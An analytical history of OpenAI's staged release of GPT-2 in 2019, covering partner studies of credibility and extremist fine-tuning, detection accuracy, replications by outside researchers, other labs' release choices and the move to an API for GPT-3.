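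It did list what it had considered before publishing the medium model. According to OpenAI, these factors included:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much work a person still had to do to produce the text
- how likely others were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon
- signs of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
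- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote product reviews to order
- demand for the model for good purposes
- the views of experts and of people with a stake in the decision

OpenAI judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and thought many others could already train something similar. It didn't say how much weight it gave each factor, and it admitted being unsure about some of them. The factors were sensible, but OpenAI could have used them to justify almost any decision.

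### Sharing the larger models under contract

In August OpenAI named four partners. Cornell University was studying how readers respond to machine-written disinformation. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing prompts that reveal a model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was testing whether programs can still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model. The November report includes results from Cornell and Middlebury and describes the other two projects as still under way.

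Partners received the model under a contract, or a secure interface for drawing samples from it, or both. Solaiman and colleagues summarised the contract. A partner paid nothing but could use the model only for purposes that the two sides had listed. It could not share the model or use it commercially. It had to report on its work every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. It needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. The contract lasted for an agreed period, but either side could end it sooner with 30 days' notice.

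This was roughly what the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for in February, though on strict terms and for very few people. OpenAI chose who could study its model and could stop a partner from publishing results it considered dangerous. There is no sign that it ever did. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the agreements took extensive negotiation, and they doubted one standard agreement could suit everyone. They suggested a laboratory might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as happens with genetic data. They noted that each extra partner made a leak more likely.

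The partners were not entirely independent of OpenAI either. Kreps, McCain and Brundage published the Cornell experiments in a journal article, *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), and disclosed that Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, had paid for the work from her research funds.

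### How credible readers found GPT-2's news stories

Kreps and Miles McCain, founder of Politiwatch, ran their first survey in July 2019 and described it in an article for Foreign Affairs, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They took the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had the public version of GPT-2, by then the 355-million-parameter model, continue the story 20 times. They kept the three most convincing attempts. About 500 people then read the genuine opening, followed by either one of these three texts or the rest of the real article. Of those who read the real article, 83 per cent found it credible. For the three synthetic texts, the figure ranged from 58 to 72 per cent.

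In August, OpenAI quoted the 72 and 83 per cent figures and made clear that the 72 came from one group of readers. The November report gives about 66 per cent for hand-picked texts from the same model. The 72 per cent is probably the score for the best text, and the 66 per cent the average of all three. If the best scored 72 and the worst 58, the average must lie between about 63 and 67. Solaiman and colleagues also reported about 75 per cent for hand-picked texts from the two larger models, which they described as statistically similar to the score for real Times articles.

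About 125 people read each text in the July survey, according to the methods *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article. With groups of that size, chance can easily move a percentage by seven or eight points in either direction. The 11-point gap between the best synthetic text and the real article is therefore only slightly larger than chance would explain, while the 25-point gap for the worst text is far too large to be due to chance.

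Kreps and McCain had tried to weed out stories with bad grammar, wrong facts or sudden changes of subject. The *Appendix* gives examples of these errors. One story made a congressman the chairman of a committee that doesn't exist, and another said that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, "is the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father". Yet both errors appear in stories that the respondents read, and more than half the readers of each story accepted it anyway.

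Part of the reason may be that every story opened with genuine reporting about a real event. Survey respondents rated only how credible a story was, on a scale of four answers from "very" to "not at all", and were not asked whether a machine had written it. MIT Technology Review read more into the results, writing that people had believed GPT-2's outputs to be genuine news articles nearly as often as those from the Times.

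The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. More than half had a college degree, compared with about a third of Americans. Kreps and McCain thought educated readers should notice more errors, so the general public might be even easier to fool. But people who answer surveys for money may read carelessly. Solaiman and colleagues cited an experiment in which Daphne Ippolito and her co-authors asked people to tell machine-written passages from human ones. Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as guessing, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better.

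The hand-picked samples represent what a propagandist with time to choose could publish. A spammer who wants thousands of texts wouldn't have that time, so Kreps and McCain ran a second test without human selection, which they reported in October. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, using the first sentence of the same Times article, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people each read a different story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4, and Kreps and McCain converted the total into a score from 1 to 10.

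The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. A reader who rated a story three out of four on every question would have given it a 7. The gain of 0.65 between the two smaller models was too large to be chance, but the gain of 0.19 between the two largest could have been. Kreps and McCain expected that even this small difference would prove real with more respondents. Of the full model's 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

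Respondents also explained their ratings in their own words. One complained that a story from the 355-million-parameter model described "2 long and bitter nuclear wars" between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the story had no human author. Others noticed errors or missing sources but still believed the story because it seemed plausible. A model that makes fewer factual errors therefore gains less credibility than one might expect, which helps explain why the scores were so close.

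OpenAI wrote that these results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because that model would be only slightly more convincing than the one already public. This reasoning holds for fake news stories, but it also implies that the August release was the riskier step, and OpenAI had apparently taken that step before anyone had run the automated test.

Kreps and colleagues found that reading the texts did little to change people's views on foreign policy. In the July survey, roughly a quarter of people said they would share the Times report on social media, and about as many said they would share the least credible synthetic text. Kreps and McCain later argued in the Brookings article *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that propagandists often want to harden opinions people already hold, or to make so much noise that citizens stop listening. A survey in which each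 person reads one article can't measure either effect.

### Fine-tuning on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They assumed such a group would care less about fake news than about flooding comment sections and forums with its views. For that purpose, the text only has to respond roughly to the original post and promote the group's ideology.

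They assembled a collection of writing for each of four ideologies. The white supremacist collection consisted of the manifestos of five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings. The jihadist Islamist collection consisted of several years of translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist collection included 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine, and the Marxist-Leninist collection contained works by Lenin and Mao and a 1988 treatise from Peru's Shining Path. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, making 500 passes through the text.

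Each copy then completed the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The researchers fed the last sentence of the output back in as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four pieces. They collected about 50 such texts per model, plus several dozen that the models generated without a prompt.

Newhouse and his colleagues had no direct measure of ideology, so they looked at vocabulary. They identified the ten words that most distinguished each model's output, and they used a program to sort the texts into four groups by topic, without labels showing which model had produced them. The groups largely matched the four ideologies. The models were sometimes inconsistent. The white-supremacist one produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, then went back to attacking Islam. This probably happened because one of the manifestos presents arguments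 against Christianity in order to refute them.

This was good evidence that fine-tuning can give GPT-2 a consistent political voice using little training material, but weaker evidence of danger. The texts would sort just as neatly by topic if the model were only copying its sources, and 500 passes over a small collection might encourage copying, though the researchers said they had chosen the number to avoid it. They had not yet tested the texts on readers. Extremists also have plenty of real manifestos to copy, so a model helps them mainly where variety matters, such as when many accounts must seem to belong to different people. Zelikman had made the same point about fake comments in February.

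### Detecting synthetic text

A public model would be less of a threat to social networks if they could reliably filter out GPT-2's text. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and setting, along with part of the training text, so that outsiders could build detectors without access to the larger models.

OpenAI's first detector was deliberately simple. It measured how often single words and pairs of words occurred, gave rare ones more weight, and learned which patterns suggested machine-written text. Half the test texts were synthetic, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the detector was right 88 per cent of the time on text from the smallest model, but only 74 per cent on text from the largest.

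In those tests GPT-2 chose each word from its full range of possibilities. Users often restrict it to the 40 likeliest words each time, which avoids strange choices. This also leaves out many of the rarer words that people use, and a program can detect their absence. On restricted text the same detector scored 97 per cent for the smallest model and 93 for the largest. But Ippolito and her co-authors found that restricted text was harder for human judges to recognise.

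For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on GPT-2 samples and real web pages. It detected the full model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on its training samples. A version trained on the full model's restricted text scored 99 per cent on more text of that kind but 50 per cent, no better than chance, on unrestricted text. The most useful training samples came from a newer method called nucleus sampling. It keeps only the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability, so the number of words kept varies from one point to the next. A detector trained on the full model's nucleus samples scored between 94 and 97 per cent, whatever the size of GPT-2 and the sampling method that produced the text. These tests used passages of several hundred words. Accuracy fell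 on shorter passages, reaching 90 per cent only at about 70 words, far longer than a typical two-line comment.

Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on smaller models' text, but those trained on a small model's text did worse on larger models' text. This was a problem for staged release, because defenders who had only the small models would be training detectors on text that was too easy to detect. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's sample collection partly addressed his concern, since it included text from all four models. But Cohen thought the models themselves were the best tools for recognising their own text, and OpenAI was still withholding the largest one when he spoke.

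Fine-tuning also made detection harder. One of OpenAI's methods used the original GPT-2 to detect its own output from the probability it assigned to the words, and was right 83 to 85 per cent of the time on restricted samples. On text from a copy of the model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76 per cent. The Middlebury group also saw accuracy drop steeply when it tested Grover, a fake-news generator and detector from Seattle, on its extremist texts.

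### Why 95 per cent accuracy was not enough

OpenAI didn't think its detector, with 95 per cent accuracy, was accurate enough to use on its own. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, a high requirement because synthetic text may make up very little of the text on a website.

Suppose that a site receives 10,000 posts and that 1 per cent of them, or 100, are synthetic. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds will flag 95 of the synthetic posts. It will also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged posts only 95 are synthetic, or about 16 per cent. If s is the share of texts that are synthetic and a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, then:

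share of flagged texts that are synthetic = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s))

| Accuracy on both kinds of text | People's posts wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 1 | 99% |

A site that deleted every post flagged by the 95 per cent detector would mostly delete posts written by people. A 99.9 per cent detector would still make mistakes, but few enough for moderators to check.

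The two kinds of error need not be equally common, however. A site can set its detector to flag a text only when it is nearly certain, so that it misses most synthetic posts but rarely flags a human one. Grover's results in the Middlebury test were somewhat like this, as it missed most of the extremist texts but was right about nearly all the human ones. Newhouse and his colleagues pointed out that such a detector could still be useful against a group of linked accounts. If it catches 2 per cent of synthetic texts and almost never flags a person's, a network that posts a thousand machine-written comments will collect about 20 flags, while an honest group of the same size will collect almost none.

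This still requires knowing which accounts belong together, which the text alone doesn't show. Solaiman and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in other signals, such as how fast an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Large platforms already used these against human propagandists and cruder programs. On this view, better synthetic text alone would not be enough for a large campaign to succeed.

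### Watching for misuse

OpenAI also looked for people misusing GPT-2. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and spoke with policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divided people who might misuse the model into three groups by skill. The least skilled had few resources and might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle group could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The most skilled were well-funded teams with long-term aims, such as those working for states.

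Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no working tools for it. They attributed the discussion to the press coverage in February, which means that OpenAI's warning had itself drawn some interest in misuse. The discussion had already declined by the May release, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues came across a few explicit public plans for misuse. In November they reported some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen nobody write code or instructions for it. Programmers had built tools for posting GPT-2's text on Reddit and on the chat service Discord, and these tools could be used for good or harm.

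Amateurs often plan in public, so the lack of activity on their forums is some evidence that they weren't planning to misuse GPT-2. States don't plan in public, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to tracking them. The report mentions in passing that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it doesn't name them or give their purpose. OpenAI was therefore watching mainly the offenders whom the cost of training a copy might have deterred. Howard had expected the worst abuse to come from foreign states, and OpenAI could learn almost nothing about them from its monitoring.

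Legitimate users were much easier to find. A former OpenAI intern had built Deep TabNine, which completes lines of code as a programmer types, and researchers at the writing-software company Grammarly had used GPT-2 to correct grammar. Adam King's website Talk to Transformer let anyone type an opening and read the model's continuation. Zhang had argued in February for making the public familiar with such text, and the smaller models were evidently enough to start.

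### What nine months could show about the full model

OpenAI released the full model in November because its output seemed only slightly more convincing than that of the 774-million-parameter model and because there was no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had published larger language models since August, but it completed the staged release partly to give future developers a full example of one.

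Some of this evidence came from the full model, which OpenAI and its partners could use before the public did, so they didn't have to guess its behavior from smaller versions. Cornell had tested the model's stories on readers, and OpenAI had trained detectors on its output. OpenAI had also checked the two largest models for bias by reading at least 100 continuations of each of several short prompts. Both models tended to portray criminals as male and to associate God with Christianity. The only significant difference was that the full model more often responded to a Bangla prompt in Bangla or a related language.

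The absence of misuse is different, because a few months without it are little evidence of what people would have built in a year. Most people had access only to the smaller models. By November the 124-million model had been public for almost nine months and the 355-million model for about six. The 774-million model, the only one close to the full version in Cornell's scores, had been out for less than a hundred days. Solaiman and colleagues had themselves written that turning such tools into a working malicious application takes time.

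Misuse also doesn't necessarily grow in step with a model's size. A spammer has little use for a program if someone must check every message, but may suddenly find it worthwhile once checking becomes unnecessary. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable. If GPT-2's smaller versions were below that point, malicious users would have ignored them even if the full model was well above it. Cornell's automated test is some reassurance, since it found only a small improvement, but it covered news stories about one North Korean ship. Solaiman and colleagues reported no experiment on phishing or impersonation, two of the four misuses that OpenAI had named in February.

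Two of the findings were arguments against release. Middlebury had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model. The best detector was also well short of the accuracy OpenAI wanted. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan. In November it described both problems but released the full model, without saying how bad a result would have stopped the release.

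The decision was still reasonable, because withholding the model no longer achieved much. Larger models were available, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate GPT-2 anyway. But that would have been true even if the surveys had turned out worse. Staged release had given OpenAI a chance to stop. If someone had built a working spam tool on the small model in April, OpenAI could have withheld the larger ones, which would have been impossible after a full release in February.

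Outsiders disagreed about the value of the staged release. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry and charity group that included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in August that it was "a useful experiment". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned whether it had needed "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need precedents when the stakes were higher, and that somebody had to set them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had done little good because others could replicate the model so easily, but that future developers would now see it as an option.

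## Replications of GPT-2 and other laboratories' release choices in 2019

OpenAI could keep a model like the full GPT-2 from the public only until someone else trained and published one. In 2019, a student in Munich and a pair of Brown University graduates each tried to replicate it at full size, and several companies and universities had to decide whether and when to release large models of their own. Most of them withheld their largest model for a while, so how long OpenAI's restriction remained effective depended on those that did not.

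### Connor Leahy's unpublished copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by following OpenAI's paper. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He did not have to pay the $50,000 that Howard had estimated for computing, because Google's research programme lent him a large cluster of its machine-learning processors for free. Leahy believed the cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and the training run took about a week. When he needed more computing, he told the programme's staff, who usually provided it without a formal application.

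Leahy had already published two smaller models, one slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 model then public. He planned to publish the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In a separate essay of about 11,000 words, he argued, among other things, that such models could push people to deal better with misinformation online, and he asked readers for objections.

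On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the model. He had learned a good deal from an hour's conversation with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, but he changed his mind only after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. But he now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. If people who delay a release are ridiculed or lose out to faster rivals, he argued, everyone will take fewer precautions. Zelikman had made essentially the same argument in February, that GPT-2 was a low-stakes case to practise on.

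By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. With OpenAI's help he had worked out its scores properly, and he published them in the *Addendum* (lower is better):

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model was the same size as the full GPT-2 and was trained on at least as much hardware, but it did far worse on LAMBADA than OpenAI's smallest model and slightly worse than the best system of 2016. Leahy judged it less dangerous than the model OpenAI had released in February. OpenAI hadn't published its training code, so he had to guess several settings. He also used a different training algorithm, because the usual one needed more memory than his processors had, and weighted his training data towards long texts.

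Leahy may have given up more than it seems by withholding a model that barely worked. He said that discovering its weakness had made him more inclined to publish, since most of the safety worries no longer applied, and he called his decision mostly symbolic. He still saw a risk that somebody could continue training from his weights and reach a strong model more cheaply. He also believed that he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he chose not to. If he had fixed them and kept to his planned release date, a working copy might have been public seven weeks earlier than it was.

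### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown, released the weights of their GPT-2 replication for anyone to download on 22 August, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that two students with no previous experience of language modelling had now replicated many of its results. They also expected the weights to help people who build detectors.

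Brown University graduate students rebuilt GPT-2's training data from OpenAI's short description of how it had collected pages through Reddit. Where the description lacked details, they made their own choices, such as dropping texts shorter than 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which tended to be less coherent. They published the result as OpenWebText. It attracted new interest when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

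They trained their model with code adapted from the fake-news generator Grover, which has the same design as GPT-2, and kept Grover's settings almost unchanged. This is probably the main reason they succeeded where Leahy had failed. Grover's developers had published code known to work, which made up for the code OpenAI had withheld.

Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000, again covered by free credits from Google. That matches Howard's February estimate for a single run, which suggests his estimate wasn't too low after all. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told WIRED that their figures suggested a model slightly weaker than GPT-2, and that nobody had yet had time to test it properly. When WIRED tried the model, it produced fluent text that often jumped to nonsense, as GPT-2's did.

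Unlike Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen released their model without first discussing it with OpenAI. They had written to the lead author of the GPT-2 paper but got no reply, and the two sides made contact only after the release. A spokesperson told WIRED that the author "gets a lot of email" and that OpenAI had advertised a separate address for such questions. It is unclear whether an earlier conversation would have changed anything, because Gokaslan and Cohen thought that releasing the model was beneficial. OpenAI had also just weakened its own case with its August report, which described the 774-million-parameter model as roughly as good as the full one at writing fake news. Gokaslan and Cohen took this to mean that their copy would add little danger.

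AVID (2023), a public database of failures in AI systems, lists the episode as evidence that a malicious person with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is true, but a spammer would have had to pay the $50,000 cost or deceive Google into covering it.

### What other laboratories did with their models

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Its three sizes matched those of the first GPT, the larger BERT and the full GPT-2. A user supplies some parts of an article, such as the headline, date and name of the newspaper, and Grover writes the rest. This gives a propagandist more control than GPT-2 does.

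The researchers had Grover rewrite articles from propaganda websites, then asked people to rate the trustworthiness of both versions from 1 to 3. The average was 2.19 for the originals and 2.42 for Grover's versions. OpenAI cited this result in August as a reason for caution, but Grover's developers considered it a reason to publish, because they had found that a detector built on Grover was the best at identifying its articles. They trained several detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested them on 8,000 others. The detector built on Grover was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best detector built on another model.

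These numbers somewhat overstate Grover's ability as a detector. The detector came from step 700,000 and the generator from step 800,000 of the same training run, so the 92 per cent applies to a defender who has almost exactly the attacker's model. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, partly answered this objection in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), reporting that Grover also recognised 96 per cent of news articles by GPT-2 without having trained on any. But OpenAI later got about 95 per cent on GPT-2's text with a detector built on RoBERTa, which is not a text generator. A good detector seems to need plenty of samples from the generator, and a developer can publish samples without publishing weights.

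Zellers also argued for release on the grounds that Grover's text was not yet good enough to do much damage and that a serious propagandist could train a larger model, since the biggest Grover had cost only $35,000. His team nevertheless published only the code and the weights of the smaller models at first, and sent the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking who they were. He admitted that this process took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules alone, so another group with a bigger model could choose quite different ones. He suggested that reviewers might one day vote on whether to release a model's weights.

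Other developers made the following choices between May and October:

| Developer | Model and date in 2019 | Largest size trained (parameters) | What the public could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-2 chatbot, May | Not stated | A demonstration, but not the large model |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute | Grover, May–June | 1.5 billion | Code, smaller models, a website; largest model for vetted researchers |
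| Connor Leahy | GPT-2 copy, June | 1.5 billion | Code and two smaller models |
| AI21 Labs | HAIM, August | Not stated | A 345-million-parameter version |
| Nvidia | Megatron-LM, August | 8.3 billion | Code, but not the 8.3-billion-parameter weights |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | OpenGPT-2, August | 1.5 billion | Full weights and training data |
| Salesforce | CTRL, September | 1.6 billion | Code and full weights |
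| Google | T5, October | 11 billion | Code, training data and full weights |

Hugging Face, which makes language-processing software, and the start-up AI21 Labs both followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI reported that AI21 described its public version as "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT‑2". For a few months, then, OpenAI's latest release set an informal limit of about 350 million parameters on the models the field made public.

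In September, Salesforce, a business-software company, released CTRL, a model slightly larger than the one OpenAI was still withholding. CTRL lets the user choose a style or subject with a label at the start of the text. Zellers had argued that propagandists need this kind of control, so CTRL may have been more useful to them than OpenAI's model. Solaiman and colleagues noted, however, that Salesforce had tried out a review process based on work by the Partnership on AI and published an analysis of the social effects along with the model.

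Google's T5 was seven times the size of GPT-2, but it is less comparable. Google trained it mainly to fill gaps in text, as it had trained BERT, and designed it for tasks such as translation and summarising rather than free writing.

### How much delay the withholding bought

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February, and OpenGPT-2 became public on 22 August. Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept a model of that size and quality off the public internet for 189 days. Howard had expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, and Zelikman expected a few. OpenAI withheld its own weights for another 75 days, until 5 November, but during that time anyone who wanted a similar model could download one.

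The delay was shorter for people who could train their own model. Grover's developers had one of GPT-2's full size by the end of May, about 15 weeks after the announcement. In August OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first public copy appeared two days later. OpenAI didn't name the groups or explain what it counted as a replication, and Leahy's experience shows that a model can match GPT-2's size without matching its quality.

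People could also use a large model before anyone published its weights. The blog post *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* describes using the full-size Grover through its website to write fiction and riddles, and calls the site a bit like a back door to the full GPT-2. The operators once switched the public version to a smaller model, then restored the full-size one. Such a website is of limited use to a spammer because its operators keep control of the model, as they would with an API.

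The best estimate of the delay is about six months for people who could not afford to replicate the model, such as petty criminals and students. A government or large company was delayed perhaps three or four months, and possibly less if it started at once.

### Brief success or certain failure

Voluntary coordination arguably worked for a while. Several groups had a full-size model by August, and no law stopped them from publishing it. Hugging Face and Grover's developers explicitly adopted an approach like OpenAI's, AI21 kept to the same size, and Leahy gave up a release he had already announced. OpenAI had asked for some months for discussion and got about that much time.

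But some of the restraint may have had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI said its conversations with other groups were difficult because they involved proprietary systems, and a company that hopes to sell a model has a reason not to give it away. It is impossible to tell how many of the unnamed groups would have published if OpenAI had never raised the subject.

The arrangement was also fragile, because any one group could end it. If each of n groups with a copy independently has a chance p of publishing it in a given period, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n. When p is 10 per cent, that chance is 53 per cent for six groups and 12 per cent for twenty. The number of capable groups was bound to grow as computing got cheaper and working code spread. Five years later, Willison (2024) noted in *28th May 2024* that one could train a model like the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in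 90 minutes for $20.

Conversation can make researchers less likely to release a model, as it did with Leahy, but they also gain recognition by publishing. Shevlane (2023) studied GPT-2's release as part of *The artefacts of intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, and found that a field in which sharing is routine offers "an insecure footing" for new rules. EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy later co-founded, argued that trying to keep language models from bad actors was futile.

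The second reading seems more accurate about weights. With better luck and closer attention to email, coordination could probably have lasted some months longer, but not years, because nobody could enforce it. The six months still had some value, because Cornell and Middlebury began their studies of GPT-2 during that time.

A week after OpenGPT-2 came out, Chip Huyen told MIT Technology Review that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for staged release to do much good. That is a little too strong, because copying GPT-2 was easy for the Brown graduates, who had Grover's code, but much harder for Leahy, who did not. Huyen also thought staged release might set a precedent, and Grover's developers said that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired their own staged release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) returned to Huyen's comment and concluded that releasing a model in gradually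 larger versions never caught on. Developers instead came to test models and add safeguards before releasing them.

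## June 2020: GPT-3 is offered only through an API

In May 2020, half a year after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large. On 11 June it opened an API that let approved customers use the model. It did not publish the weights, and this time it did not promise to release them in stages or say when it would reconsider.

### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has almost the same design as GPT-2 but is much bigger. It has 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it.

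GPT-3 also needed far more text. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept the pages that resembled good writing and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. It then added a larger version of its collection of pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books, and the English Wikipedia, which it had left out of GPT-2's training. During training, it used most of these added sources more often than their size warranted because it considered them higher in quality.

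| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training | Times the model went through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| First book collection | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second book collection | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compares GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text with GPT-2's 40. But the 570 gigabytes cover only the Common Crawl part of GPT-3's dataset, and training used less than half of that part. Publishers Weekly (2020) pointed out that OpenAI didn't specify which books it had used.

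Anyone who wanted good results from GPT-2 on a practical task had to fine-tune it on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples in the text that GPT-3 was to continue, which they called few-shot learning. To sort product reviews, for example, a user types ten reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", and then an eleventh with nothing after it. GPT-3 computes the most likely next word as usual, and because of the pattern, that word will normally be "good" or "bad". The model's parameters don't change, so the user has to include the examples again in the next request. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

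| Test (share correct) | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with several examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2% | 86.4% | GPT-2: 63.2%; previous best: 68.0% |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 64.3% | 71.2% | Google's T5, fine-tuned: 60.5% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 14.6% | 29.9% | GPT-2: 4%; Google's T5, fine-tuned: 36.6% |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the 68.0 per cent scored by a system that could look things up in 21 million documents. On LAMBADA, the examples helped because the missing word always ends the sentence, a rule that a model can pick up from a few completed passages but not from the test passage alone. The LAMBADA score calls for some caution because a bug had left some test passages in the training text, and training again would have cost too much. OpenAI estimated that the effect on the score was negligible. GPT-3 was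 still weak at some kinds of reading comprehension, and fine-tuned models remained ahead on many tests.

These results made GPT-3 easier to sell than GPT-2. Customers no longer needed thousands of labelled examples or anyone who knew how to train a model. OpenAI could also use one copy of the weights to sort reviews for one customer and answer questions for another, with only the prompt changing. A press statement under the title of OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named searching by meaning and answering questions in conversation as practical uses. Brown and colleagues also found that people struggled to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, which made the earlier worry about misuse more serious.

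### What 350 gigabytes meant for a release

At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2's weights take up about 3 gigabytes and GPT-3's about 350. A good home computer could run GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips, which had at most 32 gigabytes of memory each, so holding its weights alone would take eleven of them.

The same growth made GPT-3 much harder to copy. VentureBeat reported an estimate that training had cost more than $12 million, about 240 times what Gokaslan and Cohen had needed for OpenGPT-2. They had paid with free credits from Google, but no cloud company was likely to give students $12 million of computing. OpenAI could therefore expect to keep GPT-3 to itself for longer than GPT-2, without asking anyone else to withhold a similar model.

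### How OpenAI controlled the API

OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, limited to people it had accepted, though anyone could join the waiting list. VentureBeat reported that the search company Algolia, the chatbot maker Replika, the study site Quizlet and Reddit were among the companies that had tried the service before the launch, as had the Middlebury researchers who had tested GPT-2. Reddit was exploring whether the model could help moderate posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

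The API was free to use for the first two months. In July MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. Testers posted business memos, blog articles and computer code that the model had written. *Generation Text*, a round-up of their reactions, predicted a paid version in about two months. OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications for access in its September post announcing that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

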